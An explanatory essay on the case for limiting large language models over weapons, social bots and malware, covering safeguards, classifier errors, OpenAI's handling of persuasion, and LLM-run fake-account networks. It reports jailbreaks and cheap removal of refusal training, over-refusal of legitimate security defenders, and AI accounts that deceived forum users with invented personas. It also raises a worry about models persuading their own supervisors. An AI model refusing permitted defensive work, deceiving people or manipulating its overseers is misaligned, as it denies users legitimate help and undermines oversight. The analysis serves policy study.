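# Autonomous weapons, social bots and AI-written malware as reasons to limit large language models

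## The three harms and the kinds of limit

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text that can write prose and computer code. With tools such as a web browser or a command line, it can also carry out tasks. An agent is a model that takes many steps by itself toward a goal. The leading models are general-purpose, so the same model can draft a tenancy letter and debug a payroll system. Its developer cannot know in advance what customers will ask it to do, and a few customers will want help hurting people.

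Three harms recur in arguments that developers or governments should limit large language models. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A social bot is a social-media account that poses as a person but is run wholly or partly by software. Bots are common in influence operations, which are campaigns to sway public opinion by deception, usually with the organisers hidden. Malware is software designed to damage, spy on or take over computers. All three are older than today's language models, and none needs one. The case for limits therefore depends on uplift, meaning how much more harm someone can do with a model than without it, and in particular on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what search engines and older software already allow.

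Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence. They concede that the word is political, because people disagree about what counts as harm. This disagreement rarely matters much for malware and fake accounts, but it does for autonomous weapons, because an army that builds one does not think it is misusing AI.

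### What a model supplies, and what it leaves to the attacker

A language model can write what social bots post. It can invent a persona with a name, a biography and a writing style, and keep that persona posting and replying in whatever language the operator needs. In 2023 Anderljung and Hazell put the price of 750 words from one of OpenAI's models at $0.002. They also recount how in 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early and weak OpenAI model, to submit 1,001 comments to an Idaho consultation on the state's Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them how they had been written. A social network is harder to flood than a consultation form that is open to anyone, because the operator needs accounts that look authentic and an audience that sees them. A model provides neither, so a platform can hinder an influence campaign by demanding identity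 documents or a small subscription fee, without anyone restricting the model.

Language models can write malware and explain the code to people who could not have written it. In Anderljung and Hazell's judgement, the malware that people got from language models in 2023 was often unsophisticated, though the models significantly lowered the barrier to making it. An attacker still has to get the code into the victim's network, keep control of it there and, if the motive is money, find a way to collect. Agents that can find and exploit software flaws by themselves have reduced the work left to the attacker.

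Language models contribute less directly to autonomous weapons than to the other two harms. An autonomous weapon needs a vehicle or airframe, sensors, something that does the damage, and software that recognises objects and steers. Specialised vision and control systems usually handle recognition and steering. A language model can help to write the control or targeting software that connects the parts, and an agent could turn a typed order into instructions for machines, but neither supplies the hardware. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) also distinguishes hardware from software. It notes that attackers may find drones and powerful computers costly to obtain, while software and scientific findings spread easily, so that other people often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. Hardware has also become easier to obtain, for reasons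 that have little to do with AI. The paper's example is the Islamic State, which could launch attacks from the air because hobby drones had become cheap.

### Where the grouping comes from

Brundage and colleagues also gave the grouping its familiar form. Their report grew out of a workshop at the University of Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, a civil-liberties group and technology companies. They sorted malicious uses by the kind of security an attacker threatens. Automated hacking threatens digital security, drones and autonomous weapons threaten physical security, and targeted propaganda, surveillance and faked video threaten political security.

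One argument about labour links the three harms. An attacker normally has to choose between doing a thing well and doing it on a large scale. Spear phishing, in which a fraudster researches one person and then writes to them posing as a colleague or friend, works better than mass mailing but takes hours of skilled work per victim. A system that does the research and writing reduces this trade-off. The same reasoning applies to one person launching many drones or a propagandist tailoring a message to each reader. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to expand existing threats, introduce some new ones, and make attacks more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

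*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was written before language models could do any of this. In one of its invented scenarios, a cleaning robot recognises a finance minister by sight and blows itself up beside her, with no language model involved. The report groups the harms by the kind of damage they do, so a limit on one kind of AI system may not affect all three. It also expresses doubt about limits in general. AI is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, and the difference between a drone that delivers parcels and one that delivers explosives "need not be very great". The report says that stopping a particular development from spreading would probably be hard, though it recommends research into central licensing of access.

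Language models entered the list three years later. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a survey written mostly at the AI laboratory DeepMind, described 21 risks, four of them malicious uses. They suggested that a model could lower the cost of disinformation by producing hundreds of samples for a person to pick from, and that the biggest danger was arguably the creation of false "majority opinions". They also noted the opposite forecast, that hiring people would stay cheaper. They warned that future coding assistants might generate malware or help to create software that underpins autonomous weapons.

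The support for these warnings was uneven. For malware, Weidinger and colleagues cited a coding tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3, whose makers had suggested that such tools might make it cheaper to produce malware that changes its features to evade detection. They mentioned weapons only in a clause, without an example. They labelled every risk in the survey either "observed" or "anticipated". All four malicious uses were "anticipated", with a note that somebody still had to establish how likely they were. They added that a language model alone might be insufficient to cause such harms. Goldstein and Sastry, in *The PPOu Framework*, a proposal for judging how likely a feared misuse is, later complained that it is often unclear whether such concerns misestimate the danger. The weapons clause illustrates their point, since one plausible sentence can keep a harm on a list for years.

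### Seven kinds of limit

A capability limit is any measure that makes a model less able to do a harmful task, or lets fewer people use it for that task. The seven most important kinds range roughly from measures taken while making a model to measures taken when releasing it.

1. A developer can filter the training data, leaving out material it does not want the model to learn from. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the data for its image generator DALL-E 2. Clifford, in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the time when GPT-4 was a leading model, notes that filtering works only before training. It probably suits images better than code, because a model learns to write malware from much the same material as any other program.

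2. Trained refusal comes next. The developer trains the finished model further, on sample answers or on scores for its own answers, until it declines certain requests. OpenAI cut rule-breaking responses by 82% in GPT-4 this way, yet users found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, within 24 hours of its release.

3. A classifier is a second, automatic system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges prohibited. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one that watches for hacking requests to the company's model Claude Fable 5 and passes the blocked ones to a less capable model.

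4. A usage policy is the developer's written rules on what customers may do with its model. It stops nothing by itself. The developer has to monitor use and then warn people, reduce their access or ban them.

5. Identity checks ask who the customer is. Anderljung and Hazell suggest procedures like those of banks, with checks against lists of known scammers, potential terrorists or parties under US trade restrictions.

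6. Under a staged or restricted release, selected users get a model first, or are the only ones who get it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model in two forms: Fable, with strong safeguards, for everyone, and Mythos for organisations that apply through a verification programme. OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its hacking-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

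7. Non-release keeps the model from the public altogether. The clearest candidates are systems that somebody designed to do harm in the first place.

Governments can also restrict the hardware that models need, as the United States did in 2022 when it limited exports of advanced chips to China. But most of the seven limits are a developer's own decisions, and several bind only people who reach the model through the developer's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them without the developer's control. Whoever does so can usually switch off a classifier by changing a few lines of code, and no one can ban them from using the model. Trained refusal can be removed too. Clifford cites a study in which researchers removed it from several of Meta's Llama models for under $200.

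### When a limit is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, give the most developed answer to when to restrict a capability. They begin with the Misuse Chain, in which someone acquires the capabilities for a misuse, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. People can intervene at each stage. Against an influence operation, a developer can restrict the model or a platform can make accounts harder to open at the first stage; the platform can label the posts or reduce their spread at the second; and the authorities can punish the organisers or change the rules at the third.

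Limits on capabilities apply at the start of this chain, so they tend to be blunt. The developer sees a request but rarely its purpose. A criminal and a security consultant may both ask for the most effective ways to hack a certain network. Someone who intervenes later knows more, including what the user produced and did with it. Societies therefore deal with most intentional harm by punishing it, but there are many exceptions. For example, treaties restrict the ingredients of chemical weapons, and commercial drones come with software that stops them at virtual boundaries.

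Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses also hinders good ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and break it into two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

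Multiplied together, the two give the harm that a limit prevents divided by the benefit it destroys. Above 1, the limit does more good than damage, leaving aside its running costs and any loss of privacy. (At one point the paper's prose turns the Targetedness Ratio upside down, with lost use on top, but its equation and the rest of its argument need the version given here.)

Few people could fill in these numbers for a real model, so the paper also offers three conditions that make a capability limit easier to justify. The first is that interventions at the other stages are insufficient. Nuclear weapons are the standard case. Defence against them is difficult and retaliation is dangerous, so states have to rely on restricting access. The second is high potential harm. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in a drug-discovery program, ran it for a few hours on a 2015 laptop and got a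 list of more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The third is a targeted way to intervene, such as flagging users who produce suspicious material across many requests instead of blocking every request that contains an alarming word.

In a shorter account, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell say that capability limits are most warranted when "some or all" of the conditions hold. Each condition therefore strengthens the case for a limit, but a proposal can fail one and still be sensible. In the journal version, *Protecting society from AI misuse*, Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025) keep all three conditions and add the screening of DNA orders as an example of restricting something other than AI.

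A harm can meet some of the conditions but not others. Spear phishing, one of the paper's case studies, can do serious damage, but a phishing email reads much like a marketing email, so a filter on the model would block many legitimate requests. Software at the receiving end can check the sender's address as well as the text. The paper therefore relies on defences at the inbox, with a log of suspicious requests at the model to help investigators. Propaganda poses a similar problem, since a bot's post may read exactly like someone's sincere opinion.

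Helen Toner, a policy researcher who co-wrote the 2018 report, raises a different difficulty in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Once a developer has reached a given level of capability, she argues, the cost of matching it falls quickly, often in a couple of years from that of a world-class computing cluster to that of a gaming chip in a laptop. Governments can keep track of the few most advanced systems, but to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of everyone's hands for good, they would need ever more intrusive surveillance and would still fail. Toner still sees a use for limits, because the delay they provide is an "adaptation buffer" in which operators of critical infrastructure can rework their security and software makers can build the newest models into defensive tools. That seems right, and it adds a point missing from the three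 conditions, that a limit is much less useful if nobody uses the time.

### Who pays for a classifier's mistakes

Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and a classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 0.1% of the legitimate ones. It would stop 99 malicious requests and miss one, but it would also refuse about 10,000 legitimate requests. Even with a false positive rate of only 0.1%, about 99% of the refused requests would be legitimate.

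By Anderljung and Hazell's measure, this classifier is extremely well targeted, with a ratio of 990. But legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one, so it still blocks about 101 legitimate requests for each malicious one. If blocking a request removes all of its harm or value, the limit breaks even only when the average malicious request would do about 101 times as much harm as the average legitimate one does good. Help with an attack on a hospital's network would easily do that much harm, but one more insincere post on a social network may well not.

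In practice, a block may not prevent all the harm or remove all the benefit. An attacker may turn to another model, and a customer whom the classifier sends to a weaker model loses only part of the value. Developers also choose which kind of error to favor. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign, and calls this a safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse there could be catastrophic. In effect, the company assumed that the harm was far more than 101 times the benefit.

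An average error rate also doesn't show who is affected by the errors. In the invented example, one legitimate request in a hundred might come from people who defend computer systems, and they might receive nine-tenths of the wrong refusals because their questions look most like an attacker's. The defenders would then have 9% of their requests wrongly refused, compared with about one in 10,000 for everybody else.

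*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests that student teams made while defending live systems against professional attackers in a US competition. Every request was legitimate, but the three language models studied refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. They refused none of the requests about reading logs, but 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack. They refused requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as comparable requests without them. The percentages are a poor guide to current products because the models date from 2024 and the refusals came from the models themselves, not a separate classifier. The uneven spread of refusals is more likely to last, since defenders still have to talk about attacks.

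Explaining themselves did not help the students either. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that the writer was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed these statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to treat such claims as a trick, and attackers do make them. The rarity of a request is also a poor guide to whether it is malicious. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends weighing how often legitimate users make a given request, because refusing common ones does more harm, but cautions that plenty of honest work, such as renewing a certificate, is also rare.

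Developers can reduce the number of wrong refusals. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some Claude users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session after a change to the safeguards in September. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that two months later Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally strong. If wrong refusals in the invented example fell by 55%, about 4,500 would remain and the break-even point would fall from 101 to about 45.

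Better classifiers cannot remove the problem entirely, because a defender and an attacker sometimes type the same words. This pushes developers toward identity checks and restricted release for dual-use work, which rely on evidence of good faith from outside the conversation. An established security firm can easily supply that evidence, but a student or a volunteer who maintains free software may find it harder.

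## How OpenAI treated mass-produced persuasion, 2019 to 2025

In 2019, OpenAI withheld its best language model for nine months, mainly because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake articles and posts. In April 2025, when its models wrote and argued far better, it removed persuasion from the list of capabilities that could lead it to hold back a model.

### GPT-2, released in stages

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It was trained only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable passage about half the time. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, which named four possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social-media posts,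 and spam or phishing. The company published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems.

In May OpenAI moved from withholding the model to what it called a staged release, MIT Technology Review reported. The February version had 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Four universities and institutes studied the larger versions under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the third version, could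 still change its plan to release the full model.

The results appeared in a follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Two researchers at Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times story and asked people whether they found the result credible. Respondents accepted stories from the 355-million-parameter version about 66% of the time and stories from the two largest versions about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for the real articles. The researchers had picked the three or four most readable samples out of every 20, which favored GPT-2. In a second study, a script selected the samples, and the gap between the two largest versions was smaller than the gap between the 355- and 774-million-parameter versions. Many respondents noticed errors but explained them away.

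Detection would have worked less well in use than OpenAI's tests suggested. OpenAI trained a classifier that recognised text from the full GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy, but half of the test material was machine-written. If machines wrote only 100 of 10,000 posts, and the classifier was right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would catch 95 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 495 human ones. Humans would have written 84% of the flagged posts. Accuracy also passed 90% only at around 70 words, which is longer than many social network posts. A simpler detector's accuracy fell to 76% after OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews.

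A network of automated accounts is easier to detect than a single machine-written post. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and ran the output through an existing detector, which missed most of the machine-written text but almost never flagged human writing. If such a detector flags even one or two per cent of the posts from a group of accounts, there is good reason to suspect the whole group. Platforms can also check how fast an account writes and how many accounts share an IP address, whatever the text looks like.

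Solaiman and colleagues found very little actual misuse of GPT-2. OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and saw people discuss misusing the model, but they seemed to lack the skill to do much with it. These discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI could not have detected a state agency or a careful criminal group this way, and it knew that several governments had experimented with language models. GPT-2 was also awkward to use at scale, because someone had to check and adjust its output to get convincing messages reliably.

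### The charge of hype

From the start, many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while preventing others from reproducing its work. Giving reporters demonstrations of a model that most researchers could not test made the reaction worse. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of the teaching group fast.ai, set out the case for release because hardly anyone had argued it carefully, but did not claim to know who was right. Others compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had made faking pictures easy without destroying public trust. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never depended so much on social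 media for the truth.

The complaint that withholding GPT-2 hindered research could be tested in the case of detection. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built a similar model, GROVER, and found that it was very good at recognising its own output. They concluded that releasing large text generators helps the defence. Solaiman and colleagues found instead that RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 of equal capacity did. The RoBERTa detector needed many samples from the largest version, and OpenAI had published samples from all four sizes in May. At least for detection, then, withholding the model hindered other researchers less than the critics feared, though it was a greater obstacle to anyone who wanted to study how GPT-2 worked or build something on it.

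The delay could not have lasted much longer. By August OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter item on the first version of the report. A student in Munich had planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A pair at Brown University published theirs, partly to prove that replication was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy no longer worked against motivated people.

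The absence of detected misuse doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to wait, because the monitoring was narrow. Watching extremist forums would not have caught the student who sent comments written by GPT-2 to Idaho's Medicaid consultation that year. But GPT-2 probably added little to what a determined propagandist could already do by hiring writers. The best defence of the nine-month delay is that people used it to build detectors and draw up a sharing agreement that others could copy. This was a small example of what Helen Toner calls an "adaptation buffer". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, noted that the episode had sparked debate and that some researchers still recommended releasing models in stages.

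### GPT-3 and access through OpenAI's servers

OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, has a section on misuse. OpenAI reported little change in the threat. On the forums it monitored, it had seen a few experiments with language models but no successful deployment. Professional threat analysts told OpenAI that well-resourced groups might not find the models worth the investment, because nobody had shown them to be clearly better than existing ways of producing text. Yet in tests described in the same paper, people could tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

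Unlike GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in stages, GPT-3 stayed on the company's own servers, and from June 2020 selected customers could send it requests. OpenAI gave commercial reasons for this and noted that few outsiders could run so large a model. It also gave a safety reason, which was that it could change or withdraw access if harmful uses appeared. OpenAI could read a GPT-3 customer's requests and close the account, but it had no way to recall GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. It therefore no longer had to predict every misuse before release, as long as it noticed misuse afterwards. OpenAI later applied the same reasoning to persuasion as a whole.

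### Persuasion leaves the Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's procedure for deciding when a new model is too dangerous to release or develop further. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI graded each model from low to critical on four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It would not deploy a model that was above medium in any category after safeguards. No model was graded above medium for persuasion, but in February 2025 OpenAI kept the model behind Deep Research, a tool that compiles long reports, out of its service for software developers while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion.

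Two months later it dropped the category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm is severe, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic loss runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.
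4. The harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm is instantaneous or irremediable.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit its criteria for a tracked category. It did not go through the criteria one by one, but pointed to its definition of severe harm and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The remaining tracked categories were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

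OpenAI relies on other measures instead. Its rules for model behaviour prohibit manipulating political views, and its usage policy forbids using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. Its investigators look for influence operations and ban the accounts behind them. The company also supports technical standards and state laws on labelling the origin of content. These measures limit what people do with a released model or help others recognise its output, but they don't require OpenAI to measure how persuasive a new model is before releasing it, or to delay the release if the result is alarming.

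OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an example of the new arrangement. The company banned ChatGPT accounts that were promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel, which had plagiarised academic work and an index favourable to Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people, but the operators had already built it by the time OpenAI acted.

Criticism in 2025 was milder than it had been over GPT-2. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher at RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but his complaint was about tests of fine-tuned models, and he was glad overall to see the framework updated.

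*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the new version, called the case for removing the persuasion category "entirely unpersuasive". The author also consulted OpenAI's own o3 model, which recommended reinstating the category. The underlying worry is about future models. Persuasion by today's models does ordinary, reversible damage, but a system that could talk almost anyone, including its supervisors, into almost anything would be a different kind of danger. A company that has stopped measuring persuasion before release may be late to notice the change. I think this objection is too strong to dismiss with a definition of severe harm, though it supports continued testing more clearly than it supports holding back any current model.

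OpenAI has since brought manipulation back into one document but has not restored the test. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks and includes influence operations and election interference under it. The other three risks, hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, each have three tiers of increasing danger, but manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for the most serious risks.

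That framework is changing too, for reasons unrelated to persuasion. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework as its model Astra neared the critical threshold for hacking. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold, but the announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework.

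### How persuasive the models are

The best evidence on the 2025 decision comes from experiments that began before it and finished after it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models. They instructed the model to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these ratings with a control group's to measure the effect in points on that scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

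The average effect was 9.4 points. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the outset. About 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. Some changes to the model or its instructions mattered much more than others:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.50 |
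| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with a bare instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.43 |

The small figure for tailoring is surprising because fears about AI propaganda often centre on messages fitted to each voter. The models persuaded mainly by making many checkable claims, and accuracy fell somewhat as they made more of them. Across all the conversations 81% of claims were accurate, but when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate. Making false claims does not seem to have made the models more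 persuasive, since one model told to fabricate information made more false claims but was no more convincing.

One result supports OpenAI's decision better than the argument the company used. Using the second model to choose replies raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. Many models of that size can run on a laptop. If OpenAI had held back a large model for being too persuasive, a propagandist could have got much the same effect from a small one that no company controls.

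In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI might surpass even elite human persuaders, and it now has, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win cash prizes. The models still beat them by 4.6 points, and beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test of fundraising for Save the Children, participants who talked to a model donated 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than those who talked to a canvasser.

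The advantage came largely from speed. The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human length and pace, their lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. A social bot posing as a person can't answer every comment with 300 words in a second without giving itself away, so it would lose most of this advantage. It could still argue about as well as a coached champion debater, at almost no cost per conversation.

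Five to ten months later, the effect of talking to a model on people's opinions had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human persuader was no longer detectable. A change in a person's opinion also doesn't show what they will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI to increase the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but found no correlation between a model's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour.

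These findings meet some of OpenAI's criteria but not others. Persuasion is measurable, and few if any tools in 2021 could produce expert-level arguments cheaply. But nothing in the experiments comes near thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and most of the effect fades. OpenAI applied its definition consistently, but the definition is weak because a manipulated election might meet neither measure of severity, and voters cannot take back their votes if they later return to their old opinions.

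The substitutes also have gaps. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, a discouraging result for a policy that relies partly on showing where content comes from. Participants in their own study were also poor at noticing which conversation partners made false claims.

### From paid participants to the public

The participants had all agreed to take part and were paid. In the contest with experts, they typically spent 14 minutes in conversation, and few people would give a stranger's political account that long. If an operator contacts a million people and one in a thousand stays to talk, that makes a thousand conversations, and even a large effect on each person will not move a national electorate. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.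 Reach depends on accounts, audiences and platforms' defences, so the effects of real networks of fake accounts need separate evidence.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion on r/changemyview without telling the forum's users. The Reddit forum had almost four million members, who post opinions and invite others to challenge them. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some comments were generic, some imitated the forum's style, and others drew on the poster's age, sex, politics and other traits, as guessed from earlier posts. Posters could award a mark called a delta to comments that changed their minds.

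The researchers reported in their draft that the accounts earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. Personalised comments succeeded about 18% of the time and generic ones about 17%, against roughly 3% for people. The tiny gain from personalisation fits the British experiments. They also reported that no forum user had suggested the accounts were automated. The test was closer to real use than a paid survey, but the setting was unusually favourable because the people who posted there had asked for counter-arguments, whereas a bot on an ordinary network must first find someone willing to listen.

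The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in late April 2025, less than two weeks after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. The accounts had invented personal histories to make their points, including those of a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules already banned undisclosed AI comments, and its users had not consented to take part. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment deeply wrong, both morally and legally, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The researchers decided not to publish, so their figures remain in an unreviewed draft. An ethics board is unlikely to let anyone repeat the experiment in the same way.

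## Networks of fake accounts run with language models

By 2026, researchers and AI companies had caught enough people running fake accounts with language models to show that such accounts have a hard time finding an audience.

A careless operator exposed an early network by letting it tweet ChatGPT's refusals, which in early 2023 often contained the phrase "AI language model". Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for that phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Most of the accounts apparently belonged to people quoting ChatGPT, but some repeatedly linked to the same three sham news sites. The researchers counted 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of them and named the network "fox8" after one of the sites. Its accounts posted stolen selfies, mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and followed and replied to one another.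 They had 74 followers each on average, about 14 of them other fox8 accounts.

Of the 1,205 tweets that revealed the accounts to be bots, 81% contained a refusal by ChatGPT to write something harmful. These trained refusals exposed the network, called fox8, only because nobody checked the output before posting it. A simple keyword filter would have kept fox8 hidden, and Yang and Menczer suspected that there were many more networks like it. Detection software was little help. Botometer, a tool for spotting bots, classified nearly all the accounts as human. OpenAI's text detector did better on a test set that was half bots, but it flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts. When the researchers inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores by hand, only a few looked suspicious.

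### How far a campaign travels

Investigators usually find an influence operation when it is already under way. They don't know what its organisers wanted, and they can't poll its audience before and after. Many count views instead, which can mislead. News outlets reported that up to 126 million American Facebook users could have seen posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts around the 2016 US election. That figure leaves out every other platform and doesn't show how often each person saw the posts.

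Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed tracking where the content goes instead. Operators plant a message in some community, and a "breakout" happens when real people carry it into another. The scale has six categories:

| Category | How far the content gets | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
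| Two | Several platforms without breakout, or several communities on one platform | A pro-Chinese spam network whose only reactions came from its own accounts |
| Three | Breakout on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media | An Iranian fake website's story about Qatar, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | The musician Roger Waters calling a Syrian rescue group fake |
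| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 hack of the US Democratic Party, whose leaks led senior staff to resign |

The categories measure potential impact. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and invited one side to bring firearms. Nimmo puts the episode in Category Six, although fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim protest, about 60 came to oppose it, and nobody was hurt.

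### Two networks for hire

In September 2026 Anthropic published a threat report on misuse of its model Claude, including nine influence operations. Most of them were rated on Nimmo's scale. Companies that sold influence to clients ran two of the nine.

Anthropic traced one network of fake accounts to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The agency ran about 70 invented news sites, a matching X account for each, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the posts. Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different readers. The articles carried the bylines of invented journalists. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and concentrated on the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

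The network's political positions depended on who was paying. Its 318 articles about Congo mostly took the Congolese government's side on mineral deals and the conflict with Rwanda, but Anthropic could not identify the customers and found no evidence that a government directed the work. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of one another, adjusting the tone for each region. This pattern was a sign that the sites were not real newsrooms, but the network could publish without the staff a real newsroom would need.

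The writing cost very little. At the 2023 price of $0.002 for 750 words, 8,913 articles of that length would cost about $18. Even at a hundred times that price, they would cost less than $2,000. But most of the articles that Anthropic found drew little visible response from real people.

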